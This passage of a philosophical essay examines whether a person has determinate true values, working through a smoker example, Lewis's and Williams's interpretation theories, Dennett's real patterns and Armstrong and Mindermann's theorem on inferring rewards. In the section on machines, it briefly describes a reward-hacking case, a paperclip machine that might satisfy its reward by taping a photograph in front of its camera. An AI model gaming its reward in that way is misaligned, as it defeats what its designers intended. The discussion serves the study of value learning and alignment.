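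The smoker's past is not enough to rule out the perverse interpretation, even though cigarettes have relieved her cravings for years and she would have noticed. The standard rules for learning from evidence govern how she revises her opinions, but they put very few limits on the opinions she starts with. She could have started out convinced that, however many cigarettes had relieved her cravings, the next one probably wouldn't. She could keep that conviction for life without breaking any rule of probability.

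Asking her would not help either, because in Lewis's problem we don't yet know what her words mean. If she says "I want this craving to stop", an interpreter who has reversed her desires can also reverse the meaning of "stop". Lewis's constraints on language limit this, but they mostly require the interpretation of her words to fit the interpretation of her attitudes, and both interpretations could be wrong.

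Some freedom of interpretation is harmless. *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott's defence of Lewis, compares the contents of beliefs and desires to the numbers on a temperature scale. Hotter things must get higher numbers than colder ones, but we can choose the unit and the zero point. Celsius and Fahrenheit therefore give different numbers for the same kettle without conflicting. The two interpretations of the smoker do seem to conflict, though, because her friend would treat her very differently if he thought that she enjoyed craving.

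### The bubble problem

A friend could perhaps test whether she wants her craving to last, since she can feel the craving and act on it. Robert Williams's *Representational Scepticism* (2016) develops a harder problem, sketched by Lewis, about everything a person cares about but will never perceive or affect directly.

Suppose the smoker signs a form leaving money to a hospital abroad. She will never visit it, and it will spend the money after her death. Her "bubble" is the region that contains everything she ever perceives and everything she does directly. In the ordinary world, the hospital exists and treats patients. In a second possible world, everything inside her bubble is exactly the same, including the form and the hospital's brochure, but nothing exists outside it, and she could never tell which world she was in.

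On the ordinary interpretation, she is 99% confident that she is in the ordinary world, where signing the form has a value of 10. In the void world it has a value of 0. The expected utility of signing is then:

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

We can swap the two worlds, so that she is 99% confident that there is nothing outside her bubble. Signing has a value of 10 if she is right and 0 in the ordinary world, so its expected utility is still 9.9. If we make the same swap for everything else she could do, she will make the same choices throughout her life. We could also say that signing has a value of 9.9 for her, without assigning probabilities to the two worlds. On that interpretation, she has no opinion about whether anything lies outside her bubble and doesn't care whether it does.

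Williams proves a general version of this result. A person's choices depend on the total probability and value she gives to each combination of what she might perceive and what she might do. Dividing those totals differently among possibilities she could never tell apart would not change her behaviour.

The details depend on the theory of rational choice. Lewis had suggested exchanging the probabilities and values of a single pair of worlds. Williams shows that this can fail under causal decision theory, which Lewis accepted, because a person must weigh the possible backgrounds to her choice by how likely she thinks they are, and exchanging a single pair can change those weights. But if we exchange the ordinary background and the void for every action at once, as in the hospital example, the argument works under causal decision theory too.

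The size of the bubble depends on what we count as perception. If the smoker sees only what is in front of her, her bubble may be no bigger than the rooms and streets she passes through. If she sees the stars themselves when she looks up, it is enormous but still finite.

If rational choice were the only constraint, there would be no fact about whether she cares about the hospital's patients or only about signing the form. This is an extreme version of the question about people who offered $80 for nets to protect birds, who might have wanted to save birds or to feel that they had helped. The same doubt would apply to anyone's concern for distant strangers or for people born after her death. Williams finds it astonishingly radical to accept this much indeterminacy. He thinks a follower of George Berkeley, who denied that the world exists independently of our minds, might welcome the argument,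 but that most people will want to look for further constraints.

### Natural properties

Lewis's own repair was to treat some contents as more eligible than others. Something is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and first observed after it. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, and Lewis called properties like "green" more natural. On the usual reading, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in physical terms. If two interpretations fit a person's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one that gives her thoughts more natural contents.

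Elliott points out that naturalness was only one of several constraints Lewis proposed. Lewis also thought common sense limits what people can want for its own sake and which hypotheses they find plausible before they have any evidence. For example, a craving for a saucer of mud, just to have it, would be unintelligible. Elliott also stresses that Lewis expected people to be only roughly rational, so a smoker who lapses is not a counterexample.

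Elliott says these extra constraints serve mainly to break ties. A critic could argue that they may therefore be conventions, since fixing the zero point of a temperature scale also breaks a tie and is a convention. Lewis would answer that the constraints belong to common-sense psychology and so help define what a desire is. This seems right for the perverse smoker, since someone who interpreted everyone that way would have a poor grasp of what "desire" means.

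Naturalness is much less helpful in choosing between levels of description. If we measure it by closeness to physics, a nicotine concentration is a more natural thing to want than being free of cigarettes, which would take a very long time to define in terms of particles. Naturalness would therefore favour the chemical answer, though other constraints might outweigh it, because the smoker has probably never thought about her nicotine concentration.

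One way to avoid this is to count the basic properties of every serious science as natural, as Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed in 2016 to explain what moral words refer to. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams objects that this makes too many properties natural. If moral theory and economics each have natural properties, then naturalness can't explain why a word refers to one of these properties rather than another. The objection also applies to the smoker. If pharmacology and psychology both supply natural properties, we can't use naturalness to determine whether she values a nicotine level or her freedom.

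### Interpreting people as reasonable

Williams prefers a stronger requirement of rationality. A person is structurally rational if her attitudes fit together, for example if her beliefs are consistent and she takes the means to her ends. She is substantively rational if she also responds well to reasons for belief and action. Williams holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes her most rational in both ways.

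He illustrates this with someone who has examined 500 emeralds and found them all green. She can be structurally rational and conclude either that all emeralds are green or that they are all grue, depending on her starting assumptions. But on one plausible theory of evidence, what she has seen is a reason to believe that they are green but not that they are grue. Similarly, nothing in the smoker's life gives her a reason to think that the world stops at the edge of her bubble, and she has no reason to want an unpleasant craving to last. Both perverse interpretations make her less reasonable than the ordinary one does, so both are incorrect.

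In his *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams adds that this explains why natural properties matter. Gerrymandered properties don't explain anything, so a person who used them to make sense of what she saw would be responding badly to her evidence.

Siantonas (2023) proposes instead that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person is best disposed to know things. This would also count against the void, though it is less obvious how it would help settle what she wants. Pautz notes that even Williams says less about reasons for desires than about reasons for beliefs, and suggests that feelings such as pain might themselves give people reasons to want things.

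A rule based on behaviour faces another difficulty besides perverse interpretations. A robot could behave exactly like the smoker by looking up each response in a gigantic table. Philosophers call this robot Blockhead, after Ned Block, and few people would say that it wants to quit. Williams therefore required beliefs and desires to correspond to separate inner states. Pautz objected that this would exclude a possible person whose brain worked as one holistic network, and Williams agreed that he needed to revise the requirement. Some facts about what happens inside a person seem to matter, but it is hard to say which.

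### Whose idea of reasonable?

Lewis's charity and Williams's reasonableness both bring norms into the answer. Lewis answers the complaint that charity relies on the interpreter's own opinions by asking whether we should rely on opinions we don't hold. This is fair as advice to an interpreter, but it is less satisfactory as an account of what makes it true that Karl wants something, because interpreters with different opinions could ascribe different desires to him with equally good grounds.

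Williams can avoid this by appealing to what people have reason to believe and do, whatever anyone thinks about it. In a 2021 summary of his book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), he calls these normative facts a new basic ingredient, in addition to the physical ones. He no longer needs an interpreter's opinions, but he also no longer derives beliefs and desires from physical facts alone. He concedes, too, that his normative premises are open to dispute. Some philosophers, for instance, think it is no less reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are grue than that they are green.

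Suppose a doctor and a hedonist both know the smoker well. The doctor thinks her health gives her far more reason to act than ten minutes of pleasure does, so he interprets her as someone who values her health but lapses. The hedonist thinks pleasure is an excellent reason, so he interprets her as someone who values smoking and only says she values health. If both interpretations fit her behaviour about equally well, we can't use Williams's rule to choose between them until we know who is right about reasons. In that case, we also can't use her values as independent evidence about what she has reason to do.

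Psychologists have found that people's morals affect what they think someone's true self is. On Williams's view, *correct* morals may help determine what that person values, so letting morals influence an interpretation would not always be a bias. This defense won't persuade anyone who doubts that there are correct morals.

The norms are most useful where nearly everyone agrees, as with voids and saucers of mud. They are much less useful for deciding how much the smoker values her health compared with her cigarettes, because reasonable people differ about how to weigh health against pleasure.

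### What a machine's state leaves open

The same problem arises with machines. In *Machines learning values*, Steve Petersen (2020) observes that we usually can't tell exactly what a system values by looking at its machine state. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants an artificial system to share human values, since a small difference could matter a great deal.

Petersen starts with an ordinary machine that bends wire into paperclips. Nobody says it wants to make them, since it simply stops if the wire runs out. Suppose it can also fetch more wire, protect its power supply, try out new designs and eventually coax people into bringing it materials. Petersen thinks that at some point we should say it literally wants to make paperclips. But if its designers reward it whenever its camera shows a large pile of paperclips, it might instead want to *see* paperclips, which it could do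 by taping a photograph in front of the camera.

Petersen compares the machine to a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. The frog's brain may have represented the ball as a fly, as food, or just as a small dark moving thing, and the frog was mistaken unless the last interpretation is right. Petersen is sympathetic to Dennett's view that there is no exact answer, and that this isn't a serious problem. More senses would narrow the possibilities. If the frog snapped only at things that were also warm, "small dark moving thing" would no longer explain its behaviour. Similarly, a machine that gets separate rewards for the sight of paperclips, the feel of the wire and the sound of clips landing on a pile more plausibly wants paperclips. Petersen thinks evolution did something like this with people, who find eating, sex and caring for children rewarding in different ways.

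Extra senses would help with frogs and photographs, but not with the bubble problem. They would enlarge the region a creature can perceive, but that region would still have an edge.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021) that the intentional stance may have predicted a system's behaviour well so far without giving us any reason to trust it in very different circumstances. In reply, jbkjr agrees that we would need further assumptions about how the system works inside. The smoker's friend makes such assumptions without noticing, because he is built in much the same way as she is.

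### Could there be no desires at all?

All these rules assume that people have beliefs and desires. Paul Churchland questioned this in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981). He argued that everyday psychology is a theory, and a poor one. In his view, it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how children learn, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and fits badly with what neuroscientists are discovering. He thought beliefs and desires might turn out not to exist, just as chemists concluded that phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, did not exist. If he is right, the smoker values neither cigarettes nor quitting, and it is a mistake to look for the correct interpretation of her.

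One reply, drawn from Lewis, is that everyday psychology needs to be only roughly true. On Elliott's account, Lewis thought that words like "desire" refer to whatever states come closest to playing the roles that common sense describes, provided they come close enough. Common sense has never included much of a theory of sleep, so discovering that sleep is complicated doesn't refute it. It implies that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and this is true often enough that two strangers can arrange by phone to meet at a station and both turn up.

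Churchland could answer that false theories also make good predictions. Ptolemy's followers predicted eclipses while believing that the sun went round the earth. But astronomers gave up Ptolemy's theory for one that explained the same movements better, and no neuroscientist can yet predict from brain scans who will be at the station.

This is a strong defence of ordinary wants but a weaker one of true values. When the friend predicts that the smoker will look for her lighter after dinner, he assumes only that she wants a cigarette. His success is therefore no evidence that a single correct set of values underlies her wants.

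## The trade-off between simplicity and fit

The smoker's friend can predict her behaviour from a single desire, while Dennett's Martians would have to follow every particle in her head. This suggests that we could settle what she values without first choosing a level, by picking the simplest description that predicts her behaviour well enough. If that description includes desires, we could say that she has those desires.

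Some machine learning researchers have had a similar hope. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behavior and infers a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes or actions to represent what she wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's early argument for the method, that "the reward function often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a rule for imitating it. If we know that a driver wants to reach the airport by noon, we don't have to list his turns, and we can guess what he will do if a road is closed.

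### Counting bits

We can always repair a short but inaccurate description by attaching a list of its errors, so a fair measure of simplicity has to include the list. The description length of some data is:

description length = bits needed to state the model + bits needed to correct its errors

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains the idea with a black-and-white picture made of 900 dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then listing the strays takes fewer bits. Picking out one position among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing nine strays takes about 90.

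If a quarter of the dots were wrong, a list of their positions would take 2,250 bits, far more than the picture itself. A cleverer code can still save something. When errors occur at random at a rate q, the best code uses about this many bits per dot:

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

When a quarter of the dots are wrong, recording which ones takes 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits for the picture. When half are wrong, it takes one bit per dot, which is no shorter than recording the picture dot by dot. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone could come up with that description. By that standard, the bars are a real pattern when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but not when half are.

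The same calculation applies to the smoker. Suppose we record whether she smoked on each of 1,000 occasions when she could have, and compare three descriptions of her. The descriptions' lengths and error rates are invented.

| Description | Bits to state it | Errors | Total for 1,000 occasions | Total for 10,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She smokes after meals | 30 | 10% | 499 | 4,720 |
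| She smokes after meals, except with her sister or just after a resolution | 120 | 5% | 406 | 2,984 |
| A long rule that includes her mood, the place and her blood nicotine | 400 | 1% | 481 | 1,208 |

For 1,000 occasions, the middle description has the lowest total. For 10,000, the long rule has the lowest by a wide margin, because the rule stays the same length while the list of corrections grows with the record. Description length therefore favours one description for a particular set of data, but that can change if we follow her for another few years. A longer record also tends to favour more detail, which here includes some chemistry. None of the three descriptions specifies what she values, and the shortest account of when someone smokes may describe her habits instead.

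### Jones, Brown and Ella

Adding the length of the model to the length of its corrections also assumes that a bit used to state the model matters exactly as much as a bit used to correct it. That is true if we want an exact copy of the data, but Dennett points out that we often don't. We may want to know only that the picture shows bars with 25% noise, not which dots are wrong, or we may want to ignore the noise altogether, as a copy-editor ignores misspellings once he has seen what the writer meant.

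Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his pattern is much more complicated and his predictions take more work. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, since his method is quick and he can place more bets. Both can make money if each allows for his own error rate when he looks at the odds, and Dennett sees no need to declare one of them right about the pattern.

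In this example, Brown at least predicts more accurately than Jones, but Dennett's next example removes that advantage. Jones and Brown now interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but not all, and sometimes make different predictions. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Brown may not have understood her better, because Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, such as about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks that if their successes balance out in the long run, and neither can find a pattern in his failures that would let him improve, no deeper fact makes one interpretation the correct one.

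He still thinks some interpretations are better than others. Someone could insist that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates in foil and never meant to hurt herself, and then invent a reason for her mistake. We can reject that interpretation because it needs one excuse after another.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor would say that there is a deeper fact, the process in Ella's brain that produces her behaviour. On his view, beliefs and desires are real only if neuroscientists could find the same pattern more clearly in her brain. Dennett answers with a second set of pictures, which he made by starting with blurred bands of dots and repeatedly applying a simple procedure that sharpened contrasts. The results look much like the original bars, although the procedure never followed the rule "ten black, ten white". Similarly, a crisp description such as "she wants to quit" may summarise many small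 processes, none of which contains it.

The example of Ella shows that a tie between interpretations is possible, but not how often ties occur. In practice, one interpretation of a friend usually does better once we have known her long enough. The patterns we notice also depend on our senses and needs. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) connects this idea with the theory that the brain works by prediction.

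### Fractions for pi

Steiner makes a similar point about values by asking which fraction is the true approximation of pi. The number 3 is easy to remember, but using it to calculate the distance round a circular track one kilometre across gives an answer 142 metres too short. The fraction 22/7 gives an answer 1.3 metres too long, and 355/113 one that is too long by about a quarter of a millimetre. A child estimating the length of the track could use 3, a builder might want 22/7, and hardly anyone needs 355/113. Steiner thinks models of a person's values are like this, except that they involve a vast number of trade-offs instead of one.

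We can reject 25/8 as an approximation of pi without knowing what anyone wants the fraction for, because it has larger numbers than 22/7 and is less accurate. Some descriptions of a person, such as the one with the chocolate bullets, fail in the same way. But we can't use this argument to choose between 22/7 and 355/113, since one is simpler and the other fits better.

Two short descriptions of a person can fit her behaviour equally well and ascribe opposite values to her. The three fractions don't conflict in this way, because they all approximate the same number. If descriptions of the smoker's values differed only in precision, her friend could pick whichever was convenient.

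### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the most careful argument for this. Their model of a person has two parts. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents what she is after. A planner p takes a reward function and produces behaviour, and includes all her skill, impatience and mistakes. Her behaviour, or policy π, is a rule that gives what she would do in each situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with her behaviour if:

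p(R) = π

The argument assumes that the observer already knows the whole of π, including what the smoker would do if cigarettes cost twice as much, if she were alone on an island, or if someone asked her whether she wanted to quit. He therefore has nothing more to learn from watching or questioning her, and only has to divide her behaviour into what she wants and how she goes about getting it.

Two other kinds of ambiguity were already known, and both are less serious. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that further experiments can reduce. The first kind is as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, since doubling all of someone's rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change how she ranks her options. The second kind arises when different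 reward functions make the same option best in one setting but different options best in another, so an observer can rule some of them out by watching her in more settings. Both points assume that she acts rationally. If she may also make systematic mistakes, observing her in every possible setting is not enough.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. The smoker might value only the number of pigeons in Venice, but pursue it so badly that she does exactly what she does now. Conversely, any planner that can produce her behaviour will do so for some reward function.

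This matters to anyone who wants to help her. In this literature, "regret" isn't a feeling. It is the amount by which a course of action falls short of the best available one, measured by a given reward function:

regret = the most reward she could have got − the reward she gets

Suppose her friend can either hide her cigarettes or fetch them. She may value having them hidden at 1 and having them fetched at −1, or the reverse. If he chooses wrongly, the regret is 2, the worst possible. If he tosses a coin, his expected reward is 0 when 1 was available, so the regret is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that this holds in general. Whatever a helper does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes his regret at least half the maximum possible.

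### Five readings of one smoker

This theorem is not very surprising by itself. Scientists can always invent absurd theories that fit their data, and they normally reject these for being too complicated. The pigeons in Venice seem to need an extremely contrived planner, so one would expect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations, to rule out such theories.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler readings of a person's behaviour doesn't rule out all the wrong ones. Each reading pairs a planner with a reward, and they measure the pair's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. Every reading they compare reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so the description length is just the length of the program, with nothing added for correcting errors. They identify three "degenerate" pairs, which fit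 the behaviour but don't sensibly describe what the person wants.

The table below starts with the three degenerate readings of the smoker. The fourth reading is the intended one, which her friends would give, and the fifth is its reverse. The bit counts are again invented.

| Reading | What she values | How she acts on it | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, matching reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Does what scores highest | 10,040 |
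| Anti-rational planner, reversed reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Does what scores lowest | 10,050 |
| Indifferent planner, empty reward | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed script | 10,020 |
| Intended | Being healthy and free of cigarettes a great deal, smoking a little | Plans sensibly, but gives in to cravings | 12,000 |
| Reverse of the intended | Being ill and dependent a great deal, avoiding smoking a little | Plans for the opposite of what she values | 12,010 |

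The smoker lights a cigarette at nine in the evening, and at ten she says she must stop. On the matching reading, lighting the cigarette scores 1 and leaving it scores 0, so she has done the best thing possible. Saying she must stop also scores 1. On the anti-rational reading, lighting the cigarette scores −1, and she lights it because she always does the worst thing available. On the indifferent reading, nothing matters to her, and she lights it because she is following a script. The intended reading is the only one on which the cigarette is a lapse and the remark at ten is a sign of what she cares about.

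A friend who believed the matching reading would leave her alone, since she could not be doing better. If he believed the anti-rational one, he would try to prevent everything she does, and if he believed the indifferent one, he would have no reason to do anything for her. If he believed the reverse of the intended reading, he would bring her cigarettes.

### Why the degenerate readings are short

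The argument that these readings are nearly as simple as possible has two steps. The shortest program that outputs any planner and reward compatible with her behaviour might have 10,000 bits. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" turns it into a program for her behaviour that is hardly any longer. Another brief instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does and 0 to everything else", turns that program into one of the degenerate readings. If the two instructions take 40 bits together, that reading is at most 40 bits longer than the shortest possible reading.

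The reverse of a reading is even easier to construct. We change the sign of every reward and add a step to the planner that changes the signs back before it starts. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. This works for any reading, including the intended one.

Armstrong and Mindermann state their second theorem only informally, and it combines these results with a further claim. Suppose a reasonable reading captures our judgements about how rational someone is. Then the theorem has two parts:

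1. Some degenerate readings are simpler than the reasonable one.
2. A reading with the opposite reward is about as simple as the reasonable one.

Both parts depend on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single symbol "0" stands for the intended reading, which would then be the shortest. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the brief instructions above are in fact brief, and they acknowledge that there is no settled account of which languages are reasonable.

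The choice of language matters even for small differences in length. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit. With the invented numbers, the intended reading is ten bits shorter than its reverse, so it would be about a thousand times as probable. But in a language whose basic instruction was to minimise a score instead of maximising it, the reverse could easily be shorter. It would be strange if what the smoker values depended on which instruction a programmer chose to make basic.

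### Is the intended reading really longer?

The argument so far shows that the degenerate readings are close to the shortest possible. It doesn't show that the intended reading is longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they give three reasons.

The first reason is that people's mistakes are very detailed. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. To describe this bias properly, a reading would have to state how strong it is for each kind of goods, since it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second is that judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about the rational answer to some gambling puzzles, and a person may change her mind after hearing an argument. The intended reading therefore has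 to include information about whoever is doing the judging. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values and have not found one.

These reasons are weaker than the proofs. The smoker's behaviour is very complicated, so the intended reading could be very complicated too and still be the simplest way to produce it. If she behaves as she does because she has certain wants and a certain way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might work by calculating what someone with those wants would do. The degenerate readings would then be slightly longer than the intended one, because they would contain it plus a few extra instructions, and Occam's razor would favour the intended reading.

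Armstrong and Mindermann would answer that the intended reading contains something her behaviour does not. We can use it to calculate how far each of her actions falls short of what would be best for her. The shortfall is always 0 on the matching and indifferent readings, and always 1 on the anti-rational one. On the intended reading, it is large for some cigarettes, small for others and 0 for most of what she does. The intended reading therefore has to be longer, unless some short calculation yields all these shortfalls from her behaviour alone. Nobody has found such a calculation, though it may exist.

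The second reason also complicates the idea of an intended reading. If sensible people disagree about which of her actions are mistakes, there are several reasonable readings, and it isn't obvious which one Occam's razor is supposed to lead us to.

Another objection is that the same argument would prevent physicists from using simplicity to discover laws, and nobody thinks they are prevented. A physicist could, after all, replace the laws of nature with an empty law and put the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions. But physicists can set up new conditions and see whose predictions fail. No experiment on the smoker's behaviour could separate the five readings of her, because they already agree about what she would do in every possible situation. Someone who only wants to predict her can use any of them, but the difference matters when we want to know which part of the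 description to call her values.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting the time a program takes to run as well as its length wouldn't count against a planner that follows a script, since it takes no longer than the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate readings, but it would still allow a mixture in which the smoker follows a script on weekdays and maximises a matching reward at weekends.

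### Looking inside

If behaviour is not enough, an observer could look at how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win it. She calls, which means matching his bet so that they show their cards. This makes sense if she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing, but it makes equal sense if she wants to lose and has concluded from his manner that he has the better hand.

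Suppose we could read the procedure Alice follows, and it is one of two. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. These procedures seem to reveal opposite desires, but only if we know that a certain quantity in her head stands for her chance of winning rather than, say, her chance of losing. In a computer program, we might rely on the names the programmer gave to the quantities. A brain has no such labels, so we would have to interpret Alice's brain before we could use it to interpret her behaviour.

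The same model also clarifies the case of the patients who began to gamble on dopamine agonists. Armstrong and Mindermann consider someone whose behaviour changes because an outsider has manipulated him with propaganda, injections or brain surgery. Applied to a patient who gambles only while he is taking the drug, their analysis allows three readings:

- He is rational throughout, and the drug gives him a desire to gamble.
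- His values never change, and the drug stops him from acting on them.
- The drug gives him a desire to gamble and also stops him from acting on his values, but by coincidence he does what the new desire recommends.

All three fit his behaviour, although the third is far-fetched. His behaviour excludes only the combination in which he is rational throughout and his values never change. This doesn't settle whether the gambling was really the patients' own, the question that troubled them and their families.

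### What stronger assumptions can recover

Armstrong and Mindermann think there is hope of solving the problem, but only if an observer adds assumptions about what people are likely to value or how they are likely to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions. More recent work shows how much an observer can learn after making such an assumption, and how much his conclusions depend on which one he makes.

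*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts their result and proposes learning how people turn rewards into behaviour from cases where the reward is already known. The smoker's friend could watch her play cards for money, see how impatience affects her play, and allow for the same impatience when he interprets her smoking. This is sensible, but he has to assume that she is impatient about cigarettes in the same way as about cards. He also has to know that she was playing for the money, which Alice may not have been.

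Another approach allows for people still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who samples many kinds of film before discovering that he enjoys thrillers most. Under the weaker of the paper's two assumptions about such a learner, his average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the best action is the one he took last. But no method can guarantee recovering how much he values each option, because always watching thrillers doesn't show whether he finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

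The stronger assumption is that he chooses each option with a probability that rises with the reward he expects from it:

probability of choosing a ∝ exp(β × expected reward of a)

Here β measures how reliably he picks the better option, and his expectations gradually become accurate. How often he picks the worse option now indicates how much smaller its reward is. If β is 1 and he chooses thrillers three times as often as comedies, the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β and fixes the sum of the rewards can learn each reward from these frequencies.

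These assumptions work well for films but much less well for smoking. If the smoker has smoked after dinner on nine nights out of ten for thirty years, an observer who made either assumption would conclude that she values smoking more. On the weaker assumption, the observer's successful method gives all the reward to her last action, which closely resembles the degenerate reading with a matching reward. Both assumptions allow for mistakes that are random or that fade with experience, but not for a mistake that she keeps making and regretting all her life.

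An observer can sometimes test an assumption before relying on it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a test for the assumption that someone makes the best decisions she can when attention is costly. Her choices in several environments are consistent with this assumption if and only if they satisfy a set of inequalities. The observer should abandon the assumption if they don't. Even if they do, he gets only a set of possible utilities and attention costs, and the result does not show that she really decides in this way.

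### Strawberries, gyms and cigarettes

In all these models, someone has already divided the world into situations and actions such as "smoke" and "don't smoke". Steiner's objection concerns this division. He suspects that to find what we would recognise as a person's values, we may have to use a description that gives less accurate predictions overall than the best one available.

An observer with an excellent physical model of the smoker and her kitchen can predict where the smoke will drift, when the ash will fall and when her hand will reach for the packet. Adding "she wants to quit" increases the total description length, because it makes the model longer and there are no errors left to correct. If he instead replaces the physical model with a description in the words her friends use, the description is far shorter, but he can no longer predict the smoke or the ash. A rule that rewarded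 only accurate prediction would favour the physical model, and could lead to odd conclusions, such as that people want to emit carbon dioxide.

We can't describe the kitchen in terms of physics and use everyday vocabulary only for the smoker. Steiner's examples of the gym and the strawberry show why. If someone replaced the strawberry with another one, almost every molecule would be different, but the man who wanted it would be just as pleased. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner calls abstraction "contagious" because once we describe a person in terms of wants, we have to describe what he wants in matching terms.

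Even the word "quit" requires this for the smoker. Her physical state at a single moment can't show that she has quit, since people who still smoke aren't smoking while they sleep. Quitting takes months and depends on what she does when someone offers her a cigarette. Her surroundings must therefore contain offers, cigarettes and friends who might disapprove. Steiner compares these surroundings to what the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called an animal's umwelt, the world as it exists for that animal. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and warm mammals, which it detects by smell and temperature, while the smoker's includes a drawer that may still have a packet of cigarettes in it.

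Dennett makes the same point with an example whose workings are all visible. In mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square on a grid is on or off, and one simple rule about its eight neighbours determines its next state. Some groups of squares behave like objects that move across the grid, and in principle a vast arrangement of them, perhaps ten trillion squares, could play chess. Someone who knew this could predict its next move from the intentional stance, as with any chess computer, but he would have to describe other groups of squares as pieces, positions and threats. It would make no sense to say that the arrangement wanted to protect its queen while describing the rest of the grid only as squares.

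A search for the most efficient description might lead to everyday vocabulary anyway, at least for an observer who has to make predictions quickly. Dennett's examples suggest this, and some researchers think that many different learners would settle on the same abstractions. Steiner is sceptical, partly because the psychology people use to understand one another has changed. A doctor in 1600 might have explained the smoker's moods by an excess of black bile. His patients found that sort of description useful too, so more than one vocabulary can be useful to people with human limits.

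Simplicity and fit do not by themselves rank the levels of description, because the ranking changes with the length of the record, the programming language and what we want to predict. This removes one challenge to a premise of the argument against true values, that no description has a special claim to be the right one. It doesn't establish the premise, because some descriptions are worse on every count and something other than simplicity might favour one of the rest.

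The smoker's friends mostly agree that she wants to quit, and they have never considered whether she might be an anti-rational agent who hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree like this must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation and simplicity alone. Their agreement alone doesn't show whether these assumptions are correct or whether the friends share them only because they have similar brains and grew up in similar places.

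## Whether one level is privileged

The smoker's friends judged what she wanted by her choices, her words and her regrets, and none of them thought of measuring her blood. According to the third premise of the argument against true values, no level of description is privileged. If so, the friends were only following a habit. Defenders of their approach can appeal to what the word "values" refers to, the role that desires play, what any capable observer would notice, or what makes people act.

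### A robot with its goals written down

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies how to define agency mathematically, agrees with Steiner that human values make no sense in a description of atoms, and that we can model the same human body as wanting different things at different levels of abstraction. But he thinks the phrase "human values" still refers to something definite.

Wentworth's example is a robot that he has programmed with a utility function. At the level of atoms, the robot has no goals. An engineer who modelled it as a circuit might ascribe one goal to it, someone who read its machine instructions might ascribe another, and some of its parts might have feedback loops with their own targets. Yet when Wentworth talks about the utility function he put into the robot, it is clear which of these he means, because the phrase refers to something in his own model of the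 world, and that model already determines the level.

If he is right, a chemist who says that the smoker values 30 nanograms of nicotine per millilitre has changed the subject, like someone who describes the ink when asked about the plot of a novel. People who ask what she values already think of her as someone with wishes. This is a good reply to anyone who treats chemistry and psychology as rival answers to one question.

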